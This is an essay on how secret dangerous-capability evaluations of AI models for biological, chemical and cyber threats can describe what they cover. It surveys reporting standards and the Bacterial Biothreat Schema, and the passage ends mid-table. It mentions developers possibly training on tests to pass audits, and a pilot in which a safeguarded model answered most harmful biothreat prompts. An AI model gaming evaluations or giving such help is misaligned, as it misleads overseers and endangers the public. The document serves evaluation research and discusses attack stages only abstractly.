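# Describing What Dangerous-Capability Tests Cover Without Publishing the Tasks

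## Why the tasks are withheld and what can be published instead

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. Evaluators usually use a task suite, which is a set of items they run and report together. An item may be a written question, a practical exercise or a whole simulated environment. Evaluators keep most of the items secret and give outsiders a score and some description of the testing. To judge how far to trust the result, outsiders have to work out from that description what the evaluators tested and left out.

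### From a score to a release decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the usual arrangement in its report on cyber risk. A company sets in advance a capability threshold that would call for stronger safeguards or limits on release. It then runs evaluations, and experts judge from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on testing before release adds that evaluators should look for the most a model can do, before safeguards are added and with every tool that might raise the score. They test the safeguards separately.

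Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is a recent case. (A system card, or model report, is the document in which a developer publishes its test results.) Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it labels CB-1. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It then released the model to everyone as Fable, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had led the company to place its Astra model at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first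 model it had put there, and that this required stronger safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that one evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that developers should weigh several together. Outsiders can find it hard to see how developers do this. When Anthropic released the next version in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that nobody had said what higher number would have changed the verdict. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, nearly double the 8.4 days estimated for an earlier model, but readers could not tell how far the new figure was from the threshold.

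A finding that a model falls short of a capability threshold most needs an account of what the test suite contained, because a low score is reassuring only about what was tested. Coverage matters less when a model does well. If it solves hard tasks in one part of the suite without having memorised the answers, it has the capability, even if the rest of the suite is patchy.

Such an account has to start from a threat model, which states who might attack, how, and what help from AI would matter to them. The *Issue Brief* warns against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources, and gives the example of a thief who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power to train it much further. Different attackers need different help, so the same 50 questions might cover one threat model well and barely cover another.

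### Two reasons for secrecy

Evaluators withhold tasks partly because of information hazards, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as risks that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious form is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A difficult question about weapons production, published with its marking scheme, could easily be one. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which drawing notice to a potent possibility raises the risk even if the facts are already public. He argued that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary must find out which are likely to work, so pointing out the few best ones does much of the search for him.

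Other people could also fine-tune (further train) their own models on a test suite and so build the capability it was meant to detect, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on this kind of testing, warned. Researchers who run or publish studies of AI help with weapons may also inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine.

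The other reason is contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a test posted online may end up in the training data. The model can then produce the answer from memory, which inflates its score. The Frontier Model Forum raises this concern about capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string of text, because many have published solutions. A developer could also deliberately train on the test to pass an audit. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommends keeping some evaluations private for both reasons. Changing a few words of a public item is not enough. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests that a new test is different enough from an old one only if spotting the connection between them is harder than solving the new test outright.

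These two reasons call for withholding different things. An evaluator worried only about contamination needs to withhold the exact items, their answers and close variants, but could publish everything else, including the title of every task. Reading that a suite contains eight questions about locks does not make a model better at answering them.

Even the titles of tasks can be too hazardous to publish. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) divided an attack with bacteria into nine categories, 27 elements within them, and 117 tasks. They published the categories and elements, which they thought abstract enough to add nothing to the existing literature, but restricted the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because it might serve as a step-by-step "blueprint". The tasks are steps an attacker would have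 to take. The researchers had not yet written the prompts that would go to a model, so contamination cannot explain the restriction. Bostrom's search argument can explain it, because an attacker might find many of the steps separately in the open literature, and a complete list in order would save him the work of finding and arranging them.

Contamination and hazardous content also remain problems for different lengths of time. Once every new model passes a suite, evaluators lose little if its items leak into training data, so they could publish it if contamination were the only concern. Any hazardous content would still be hazardous, though. Harmless stand-ins tend to have the opposite problem. A question about growing a safe bacterium gives an attacker fairly little help, but it stops being a good test as soon as models have seen the answer.

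Bostrom noted that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable. Blacking out one row of a table might draw more attention to that row than a dull label would.

### Three kinds of coverage description

Evaluators can publish more than a score without revealing the tasks. A coverage description identifies the parts of a threat model that a suite tests, by category rather than by task. Coverage descriptions come in three main kinds, which evaluators can combine.

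A taxonomy sorts the tasks by subject or type. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents refuse risky biology requests, labels each task by biosafety level, class of biological agent, type of request and technical field. Such labels show readers what a suite covers while revealing very little of the tasks themselves.

Another kind of description maps tasks to an attack chain, the series of stages an attacker must pass through from planning to effect. For biological attacks, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing a larger quantity), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. For cyber attacks, the Frontier Model Forum notes that companies often borrow an existing sequence such as the Cyber Kill Chain. The Forum's list of skills to test includes reconnaissance (scouting the target),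 writing malicious code, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and moving through a network.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a suite of biology tasks for AI agents, argues for testing by stage because, if each task corresponds to a step on the way to harm, the results together can indicate whether a model would complete the whole route. A missing stage makes that estimate much less precise. Suppose an attack has four stages, success at one does not affect the odds at the next, and a model succeeds nine times in ten at each of the three stages in the suite. Its chance of getting through those three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If nobody has tested the fourth stage, the model's chance of completing the attack could be anything from zero to 73%.

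Organizations divide the process into stages differently. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biology evaluations has six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. Its "build" stage combines OpenAI's magnification and formulation stages, and OpenAI's list of five has no separate stage for "design" or "amplify". A suite might therefore have tasks at all five of OpenAI's stages but none at two of the Forum's.

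The remaining kind of description is a difficulty distribution, which gives the number of tasks at each level of difficulty and explains how the evaluators set the levels. The total number of tasks alone can be badly misleading. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks now reveal little about current models, and that recent gains came mostly on the difficult ones. A suite of 500 tasks may therefore have only a few dozen that can still separate a new model from an old one. How the levels were set matters as much as the counts, since "hard" could mean hard for a student, a specialist or last year's model. *What Makes an Evaluation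 Useful?* includes, as a minimum requirement, that readers can easily see how the difficulty of a test relates to the threshold it informs.

Reporting standards such as STREAM try to settle how much of this information a developer should give. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which covers what companies might show outside evaluators, lists under "substantial" disclosure both the number of test items and the percentage of the distribution they cover. The percentage is much harder to supply, because someone must first define the full distribution.

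### Twenty tasks about a locked office

To see how the three kinds fit together, suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could help a burglar break into a locked office at night and steal a document. They write 20 tasks and keep them secret.

Their taxonomy has four subjects: locks (nine tasks), alarms and cameras (four), floor plans (four) and staff habits (three). Their attack chain has four stages. They rate a task easy if an experienced security consultant needs up to ten minutes for it, medium if up to two hours, and hard if longer. This table breaks the tasks down by stage and difficulty.

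| Stage | Easy | Medium | Hard | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the visit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Getting through the door | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Finding the right room | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaving unnoticed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All stages | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 |

The right-hand column shows how the tasks map to stages, and the bottom row shows the difficulty distribution. Each of the 12 cells combines one stage with one difficulty level. The table would not help a burglar or a model that saw it in training. Publishing the 20 task titles in order would not spoil the test either, but it might give a burglar something like a plan.

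A coverage gap is a part of the threat model that the suite does not test, or tests too thinly to support a conclusion. The table has one clear gap of the first kind, since the suite has no hard task for finding the right room. Even if the model fails all four hard tasks, the evaluators would not know whether it could guide a burglar through a confusing building.

Failing every task in a cell is weak evidence of inability when the cell has few tasks. If a model fails all *n* tasks, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For the single hard task on leaving unnoticed, this limit is 95%, so one failure rules out almost nothing. Three failures lower the limit to 63%, and it takes 29 to get it below 10%. The formula is valid only if the tasks are a random sample of everything that could belong in the cell. Evaluators write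 tasks by hand, usually about what they know best, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The table has been enough for the reader so far, but it can't reveal every gap in coverage. Suppose all nine lock tasks concern doors that open with a key, and the office has an electronic badge reader. The row for getting through the door has more tasks than any other, and the taxonomy lists a reassuring nine for locks, but the numbers in both would be the same if half of those tasks had been about badge readers. Or suppose the most likely burglar has a friend on the staff who will let him in. The table has no row for recruiting a friend. An experienced guard might notice the omission, since the list of rows is public, but only by already knowing that burglars can get in this way.

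The invented table is easy to check because whoever made it up also made up the tasks. With a real suite, only the evaluators have the tasks, and other readers have at best the table. The question is whether those readers could work out from the table alone what was not tested.

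## What the reporting rules ask developers to disclose

Outsiders can look for gaps in a coverage table only if the developer publishes one, and none of the main reporting rules requires that. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biological tests is a recommendation, as is STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed for model reports. The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law, and California's SB 53 is itself a law. Developers who follow any of these have to disclose something about their testing, but they can largely decide how much to reveal about its scope.

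### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief from March 2025, divides the information from a biological evaluation into three tiers: public, trusted networks and private. It reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies. By default, the brief has evaluators share information more widely only if they are highly confident that this will not create an information or attention hazard.

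The public tier includes the research question, the field of biology, the general method, the background of any human participants, the names of the models, the main findings and the study's limitations. Evaluators who use a benchmark should also publish one example question, without hazardous details such as the name of a virus. If the benchmark is already public, they should report their methods and results in full.

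A reader might therefore learn that a suite tested the troubleshooting of virology experiments without learning whether it had ten questions or a thousand, because the Forum does not ask for the number. Its closest request is in its advice on limitations, which asks evaluators to state whether a benchmark was a single question or a series.

Trusted networks include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. They may see fully specified threat models, detailed methods and interpretation of results, and the enhancements (such as fine-tuning) that evaluators used to raise a model's score. The private tier covers training data, private datasets (which would include most secret test items) and exploitable weaknesses in particular models. Only those who need this information to make decisions, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency,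 should get it. But the Forum accepts that evaluators may sometimes want to share private test sets within a trusted network.

The Forum puts fully specified threat models in the trusted-network tier, explaining only briefly that experts need them for technical discussion and that wider disclosure carries risks. Bostrom's search argument applies here, since a full threat model shows an attacker which route is promising and where help would matter most. For the most destructive threats, the Forum wants these models to stay mostly private even within trusted networks.

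This makes coverage much harder to judge. If readers don't know that the evaluators of the locked office were worried about an inside accomplice, they can't object that the test suite doesn't include one.

The right tier can also depend on the results. Evaluators may withhold even the sub-field of biology they tested if their findings make it sensitive. Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the results contain less that could cause harm. If a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators may publish little beyond the overall risk level.

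Anthropic's September 2026 system card contained both kinds of finding, because the company judged that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. On the Forum's reasoning, Anthropic could have kept quiet about the CB-1 tests and should have been more open about the CB-2 tests. That may be hard if some tasks inform both judgments.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists issue briefs through the end of July 2026, but they include no revised version of the tiers and no equivalent for cyber tests.

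### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, drawing on feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only the "minimum", and nothing otherwise. Only information in the model report counts. The criteria assess the reporting rather than the tests, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it gives readers enough information to see the test's flaws.

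Three of the criteria concern threat relevance.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the evaluation | The type of actor, the misuse vector (for example, known or novel agents) and the AI capabilities of concern, with enough context to infer which threat model the test informs | The specific threat model and capability for this test, a short justification of the test as a measure of them, and any major limitations |
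| Strength of the evidence | Whether the test could give strong evidence that a model has or lacks the capability, or a statement that it plays no part in the risk assessment | The scores that would count as such evidence, the reason for choosing them, when the evaluators set them, and any departure from the test designer's interpretation |
| Example item | One item with a sample answer, redacted if necessary, that still shows how complex the task is | Whether the item is representative in difficulty and threat relevance and, if not, how it differs |

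The sample answers McCaslin and colleagues wrote for imaginary developers are quite informative about coverage. One describes a threat model in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000 tries to make one of the pathogens that the US government regulates most tightly. The developer admits that its benchmark does not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons. In another, the developer warns that about 30% of the questions concern a narrow set of laboratory techniques that most attackers would probably not use. Admissions like these in a real report would let readers start to identify what the tests leave out.

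STREAM's criterion on the number of items also requires, at minimum, a clear count of the unique questions or tasks that the model faced. If the evaluators used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how they chose the subset. The choice can change what a score means. Choosing unusually hard items may set the bar for concern too high, while concentrating on one worrying capability may make the test more relevant.

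To show how a developer might redact an example item, McCaslin and colleagues invented a question about modifying a pathogen. They blacked out the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps, but left the number of steps and the approximate length of the missing passages visible, so readers can see how much detail a good answer needs. They also included a note placing the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. The percentile is of limited help because it compares the question only with others in the same secret test.

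### Public threat models and attestation

Even the STREAM minimum requires a developer to publish the actor, the misuse vector and the capability, whereas the Forum reserves fully specified threat models for trusted networks. The Forum does not define "fully specified", but it probably means more detail than the STREAM minimum requires, in which case the two are compatible. A developer could write "novices, known viruses, help with laboratory troubleshooting" without naming a virus or a procedure, and the Forum's public tier already allows about this much detail. McCaslin and colleagues also removed or changed criteria that consulted experts had flagged as sensitive.

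Some conflicts remain. The Forum lets evaluators withhold the sub-field of biology when the results make it sensitive, but STREAM gives the difference between viral and bacterial agents as an example of a misuse vector, so a developer who withheld it might not meet STREAM's minimum. For full credit, the developer must also explain why the test is a good measure of the threat, and the STREAM reporting template suggests relating the capability to current bottlenecks. A public list of the steps that attackers find hardest could be an attention hazard even if it names no method, but it is also what readers most need to judge whether a suite tests the right things.

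The two also differ on elicitation, the techniques evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. STREAM requires a public list of these techniques. The Forum put them in the trusted-network tier, though it noted that many experts wanted them public.

A developer can avoid these conflicts with an attestation, a public statement by an independent party that has seen the withheld details. STREAM counts omitted sensitive information as reported if the model report confirms that the developer shared that specific information with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides an attestation about it. Developers can use this rule for any detail they reasonably believe is too hazardous to publish, including details that McCaslin and colleagues did not foresee.

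How much readers learn about coverage depends on the wording of the attestation, which STREAM does not prescribe. If an institute confirms only that it has received the tasks, readers learn nothing about gaps, but they learn a good deal if it reports that it looked for missing attack stages and found none. In one of the sample answers, an imaginary developer reports that it assessed 12 threat scenarios that it cannot describe, and that six US government biosecurity experts confirmed that its testing process captures the most relevant capabilities. This gives readers a count and an outside opinion on coverage, though they have to take the opinion on trust.

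### What a report with full marks can leave out

None of the 28 criteria requires a developer to report how many items cover each attack stage or to list what the evaluators did not test. But a developer whose test mixes answer formats has to give the proportion of each. Readers will therefore learn what share of the questions were multiple choice, but perhaps not what share concerned acquiring materials.

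The requirement closest to a list of gaps is that developers note major limitations in a test's threat relevance. It applies only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored such a requirement, so a developer who discloses a gap may score no better than one who doesn't. This is a weakness in a standard meant to let readers identify gaps in the risks that evaluations cover.

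If the evaluators of the locked office followed STREAM fully, they would describe the burglar, name the skill they were testing, give the score that would rule it out, print one redacted task and state that there were 20 tasks. They would not have to publish the table. Their report could describe the skill as "breaking into buildings" and still get full marks even if all 20 tasks were about locks.

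Asking developers to state what they exclude is feasible, because reviewers already do this for whole areas of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies partly on whether they document and justify the risks they exclude. It criticises one company for not explaining why it left out chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Reviewers could apply a similar criterion to model reports by checking whether they state which stages or routes within biology the evaluators left out.

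Some developers volunteer part of this information. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which concerns a coding model from Meta, includes a table of chemical and biological tests. Its rows cover knowledge and experimental design, and its columns separate public tests, private tests of dual-use skills and private tests of high-risk skills. Meta also gives a useful warning that the suite does not cover every capability that could help in the real world, but it does not tell readers where the gaps are.

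STREAM was still at version 1 in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide from April 2026, still cites the original chemical and biological standard. There seems to be no later version and no extension to cyber tests, although McCaslin and colleagues expected that extension to be relatively straightforward.

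### The European Code of Practice

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a regulator sees far more than the public does. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers who don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

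The Code sets the scope of testing by area of risk. For every model the Code covers, signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and large-scale manipulation. They must write scenarios for each risk and run evaluations that are at least state of the art. The definition of the weapons risk includes design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. The definition of the cyber risk includes finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, using them in operations and scaling up attacks. Both definitions resemble attack chains, but the Code does not require a test for every stage.

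Before releasing a model, a signatory must normally send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and describe the tests and tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with humans. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

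The signatory must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Random samples are better evidence than one example that the developer picked, but five can miss a whole stage. If an official received five of the 20 locked-office tasks at random, there would be about a 40% chance that none came from the three tasks on leaving unnoticed, and the official could easily mistake that tested stage for a gap. But the sample would contain two lock tasks on average, both about keys, which might prompt the official to ask about badge readers.

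The Code does not require the breakdown that would answer such questions directly, but it does require evaluations to have "external validity", meaning the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It suggests that developers could show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and how diverse it is. Either a good account of coverage gaps or a paragraph about software settings could meet that suggestion.

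The public gets much less. Signatories must publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but it need not describe the tasks, state how many there are or mark what the developer removed. The European Commission also exempts models that are about as safe as, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process.

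### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish information. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue (MultiState, 2025). The disclosure rules are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which took effect at the start of 2026.

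When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put these in a system card. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. The law encourages but does not require developers to follow industry best practice in these disclosures, so a company could comply without meeting STREAM's criteria.

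SB 53 leaves the scope of testing largely to the developer. The summaries cover the assessments that the developer carried out under its own safety framework, and the law does not list attack stages or set a minimum number of tasks. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might break this rule if it claimed to have tested every stage of an attack while knowing that it had skipped one. Legislators reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

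The law is stricter about redactions. A developer may redact a published document only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These descriptions could be useful to outsiders because, for example, a developer that writes that it removed the names of three pathogens to protect public safety tells readers what kind of information is missing and how much.

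*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how outside evaluators could report on their work inside AI companies, suggests that evaluators state whether the redactions are material to their conclusions. California does not require this, but it would help readers tell whether a missing passage was a pathogen's name, which they could probably do without, or the only evidence that the evaluators had tested a particular stage.

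The redaction rule leaves a large loophole in coverage reporting because it applies only to material that a developer removes from a document. If a summary never mentioned the attack stages, the developer does not have to explain the omission. A developer could leave out an entire coverage table without giving a reason, even though it would have to justify blacking out a single row.

Models that a company uses only internally get even less public scrutiny. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and legislators dropped an earlier plan to make these assessments public. IAPS, the think tank that published the guide to internal risk reporting, notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least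 six weeks before the public announcement. During such a period, the law gives outsiders no right to know what the developer tested.

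## The Bacterial Biothreat Schema: publishing categories and counts, restricting the task list

Ackerman and colleagues published a table of the number of attack tasks in each of their nine categories, though no reporting rule required it, and kept the list of tasks restricted. The table is in the first of three papers, all from December 2025, where they set out the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, a breakdown of what someone would have to do to carry out an attack with bacteria. In the second paper they turned the schema into a set of prompts called the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, and in the third they tried the benchmark on a model. An outsider can therefore follow the coverage of a mostly secret test suite from the first outline to the results, though with some guesswork.

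### How ten experts built the schema

The schema is a hierarchy. Its categories are the broad parts of an attack, such as acquisition and production. Categories divide into elements, and elements divide into tasks, which are things an attacker would need to do or would benefit from doing. Each task has a set of queries, the questions an attacker might ask to learn how to do it. The queries are the basis for prompts, the text that a model receives.

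The researchers drafted the categories and elements from their own earlier work and the existing literature, then asked ten biosecurity experts to look for anything missing or misconceived. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction and the White House science office. The review showed that attackers often would not follow a single sequence of steps, because they might return to earlier steps or choose between alternative routes. The researchers therefore called the result a "schema" rather than the more usual "chain".

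The same ten experts then listed the tasks. The researchers asked for as complete a list as possible, but told the experts to start with the elements they knew best and the tasks they thought most important. They also asked for tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years and that were specific to biological weapons, rather than common to many kinds of terrorism. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 117 tasks.

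The experts gave each task three labels. The first is whether the task is essential to an attack or only makes success more likely. The second is its context, meaning whether it applies to every attack or only to certain bacteria, objectives or routes. The third is whether it is technical, operational or a mixture of the two. The experts also estimated how much a language model could help with each task, from "none" to "extensive".

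These labels would be very useful to outsiders, but the published counts don't use them. Acquisition, for example, has 24 tasks, but readers can't tell how many are essential or how many belong to alternative routes, when an attacker would need only one route. A count of essential tasks in each category would probably reveal little. It would be riskier to publish the number of tasks where the experts expected extensive help from AI, since this could show attackers where a chatbot would help them most.

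### What the researchers withheld

Ackerman and colleagues restricted the ordered task list because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack, and they also withheld part of the schema itself. After a review of information hazards, they removed the details of the last four categories from the public version, so its appendix lists the 16 elements in the first five categories and omits the other 11. People with an established record of work on AI safety can request the full schema. The researchers left it to a separate formal review to decide whether anyone outside their team should see the whole structure, including every task and query.

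The review may have taken months. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an update on research supported through its AI Safety Fund, described a finished set of about 1,000 prompts, with the dataset and papers awaiting an information hazard review. The papers came out six months later.

The researchers withheld the elements of four categories but kept those categories in the table of counts. Readers can see that weaponization has three elements and ten tasks, but not what they are. Bostrom described how concealing information can show an adversary what is valuable. Withholding whole categories avoids this problem because readers can't tell which of the 11 elements worried the reviewers. The drawback is that outside experts can propose missing elements for acquisition, where the list is public, but not for weaponization.

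### Reading the table

This table gives the published counts, and the last column divides queries by tasks. Operational security means avoiding discovery, and it applies throughout an attack.

| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries | Queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 | 12.1 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 13.0 |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 | 16.6 |
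| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 11.6 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 13.4 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 | 11.3 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 11.4 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 | 7.3 |
| All categories | 27 | 117 | 1,361 | 11.6 |

An outsider can see that no category is empty. Acquisition and production together account for 40% of the queries, which seems reasonable for the stages where an attacker has to obtain and grow the bacteria. The schema also has categories for choosing a target and avoiding discovery, which OpenAI's five biological stages do not cover separately.

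The number of queries in a category depends partly on how finely the experts divided that stage into tasks, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers cared more about the stage. Bioweapon determination, the stage at which someone decides to use such a weapon and what for, has 181 queries, while weaponization has 113. But determination also has 15 tasks to weaponization's ten, so the two have almost the same number of queries per task. If the experts had split each weaponization task in two, the category would have had 20 tasks, and probably many more queries, without covering anything new. The experts also started with what they knew best, so a category with many tasks might be one that several of them specialised in.

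The low ratio for attack enhancement is harder to explain. It has six queries per task, about half the average, and operational security has just over seven. These two categories may have been covered less thoroughly from the start, or their tasks may have been simpler and raised fewer questions.

Even a large difference in the number of queries is only indirect evidence about testing, because nobody gives the queries to a model. The table also has no difficulty levels. In the locked office example, readers could see that the suite had no hard task for finding the right room. Here they can see that acquisition has 279 queries, but they can't tell how many are hard.

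### How 2,991 queries became 1,361

Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote the queries. The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar background, with little or no technical training in biology. They were meant to ask the sort of questions an attacker without expertise might ask. Each task went to at least three writers, including at least one expert, and tasks where the panel expected AI to help extensively went to five. The researchers suggested that each writer produce roughly 5 to 15 queries per task. The writers produced 2,991 in total, or about 26 per task.

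Reviewers then cut more than half of these. They removed queries that people could easily answer without AI and queries that made no sense. They merged duplicates or kept the best version. They also set aside queries about terrorism in general, for possible use in other safety benchmarks, and some queries so specific that they already resembled prompts.

It's good that the researchers announced these exclusions, but the final distribution is difficult to interpret because they did not publish how many queries each exclusion removed or how many each category had beforehand. The operational security category ended with 95 queries. It might have started with 200, which would suggest that the writers found relatively little to ask. Or it might have started with 500 and lost most of them, mainly because the questions would have been just as useful to someone planning a bombing.

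Attack enhancement has five tasks, so three writers who each met the minimum of five queries per task suggested in their instructions would have written at least 75. Only 30 remain, which would mean reviewers removed at least 60% of the queries in this category, compared with 54% overall. Filtering therefore probably explains part of the low count, but the researchers allowed writers some flexibility, so the true percentage removed could be lower.

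The exclusion of general terrorism queries matters most for coverage. It makes sense for a benchmark about biology, but an attacker would still need the answers to those queries. Unless another benchmark uses the reserved queries, that part of the threat model will go untested, and the table of biological queries won't show the gap.

### From queries to 1,010 prompts

The queries were only one source for the final benchmark. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from three sources. Writers produced some through a web-based process, participants in a red-teaming exercise produced others while playing attackers, and the researchers took more from existing benchmarks. They linked the candidates to the tasks and queries in the schema, removed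 duplicates, checked the quality of the rest and kept only prompts that could reveal uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get without the model. This left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven.

The team judged uplift by whether someone could easily answer a prompt with ordinary search tools. A prompt could qualify if the information might not be online, if it would take hours to find, if the question needed further analysis, or if a search gave a wrong answer. This sets a minimum difficulty but doesn't show how many prompts are far above it. It also means that a category may have few prompts because search engines already answer most of its questions, which would make the low count less worrying.

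For *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, experts wrote prompts first, and the team then looked for gaps in coverage and filled them in a second round of writing. Starting with a schema instead makes it easier to notice a missing subject before anyone writes a prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that enough prompts on that subject will survive screening.

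### The pilot and its hidden counts

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, ran the prompts on an unnamed model with its safeguards switched on. The model refused only 8.1% of them, although the researchers would expect a safe model to refuse most. Subject-matter experts graded the answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public. They also rated how novel each answer was and how likely they would have been to accept it rather than look elsewhere.

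The answers were accurate but often incomplete, averaging 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. The researchers set a cautious threshold of 6 on each scale and a more tolerant one of 8. About 88% of the answers reached the cautious threshold for accuracy and 42% for completeness, but only 10% reached it on all three scales. Only 1% reached the tolerant threshold on all three. The researchers concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ under the cautious threshold and A- under the tolerant one.

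The percentages are more reliable than the grades. The B+ is the average of a C and two As, but the paper's conversion table, read as labelled, turns the same cautious results into an F and two Bs. The published grades fit the table only if the headings for the cautious and tolerant standards are swapped. The combined risk score, which has thresholds of 55 and 70, has a similar problem. Its printed formula multiplies a danger term by a term for accuracy and completeness, which would give a typical answer a score of around 300. Adding the two terms gives about 35, close to the reported average of 33, so the multiplication sign is probably a misprint.

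The researchers report the pilot results for each category as percentages, without the number of answers behind them, but these numbers are easy to recover. For operational security, the percentages include 6.9%, 41.4% and 72.4%, which match 2, 12 and 21 answers out of 29. The same method works for every category, and together the recovered numbers reproduce the overall percentages. They also give 124 answers above the cautious threshold for combined risk, matching the reported total.

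| Category | Share of queries | Graded answers (worked out) | Share of graded answers | Above cautious risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 13% | 173 | 14% | 8.7% |
| Target selection | 7% | 62 | 5% | 19.4% |
| Agent determination | 10% | 159 | 13% | 11.3% |
| Acquisition | 20% | 208 | 17% | 5.3% |
| Production | 20% | 318 | 26% | 9.1% |
| Weaponization | 8% | 119 | 10% | 12.6% |
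| Delivery and execution | 13% | 142 | 12% | 15.5% |
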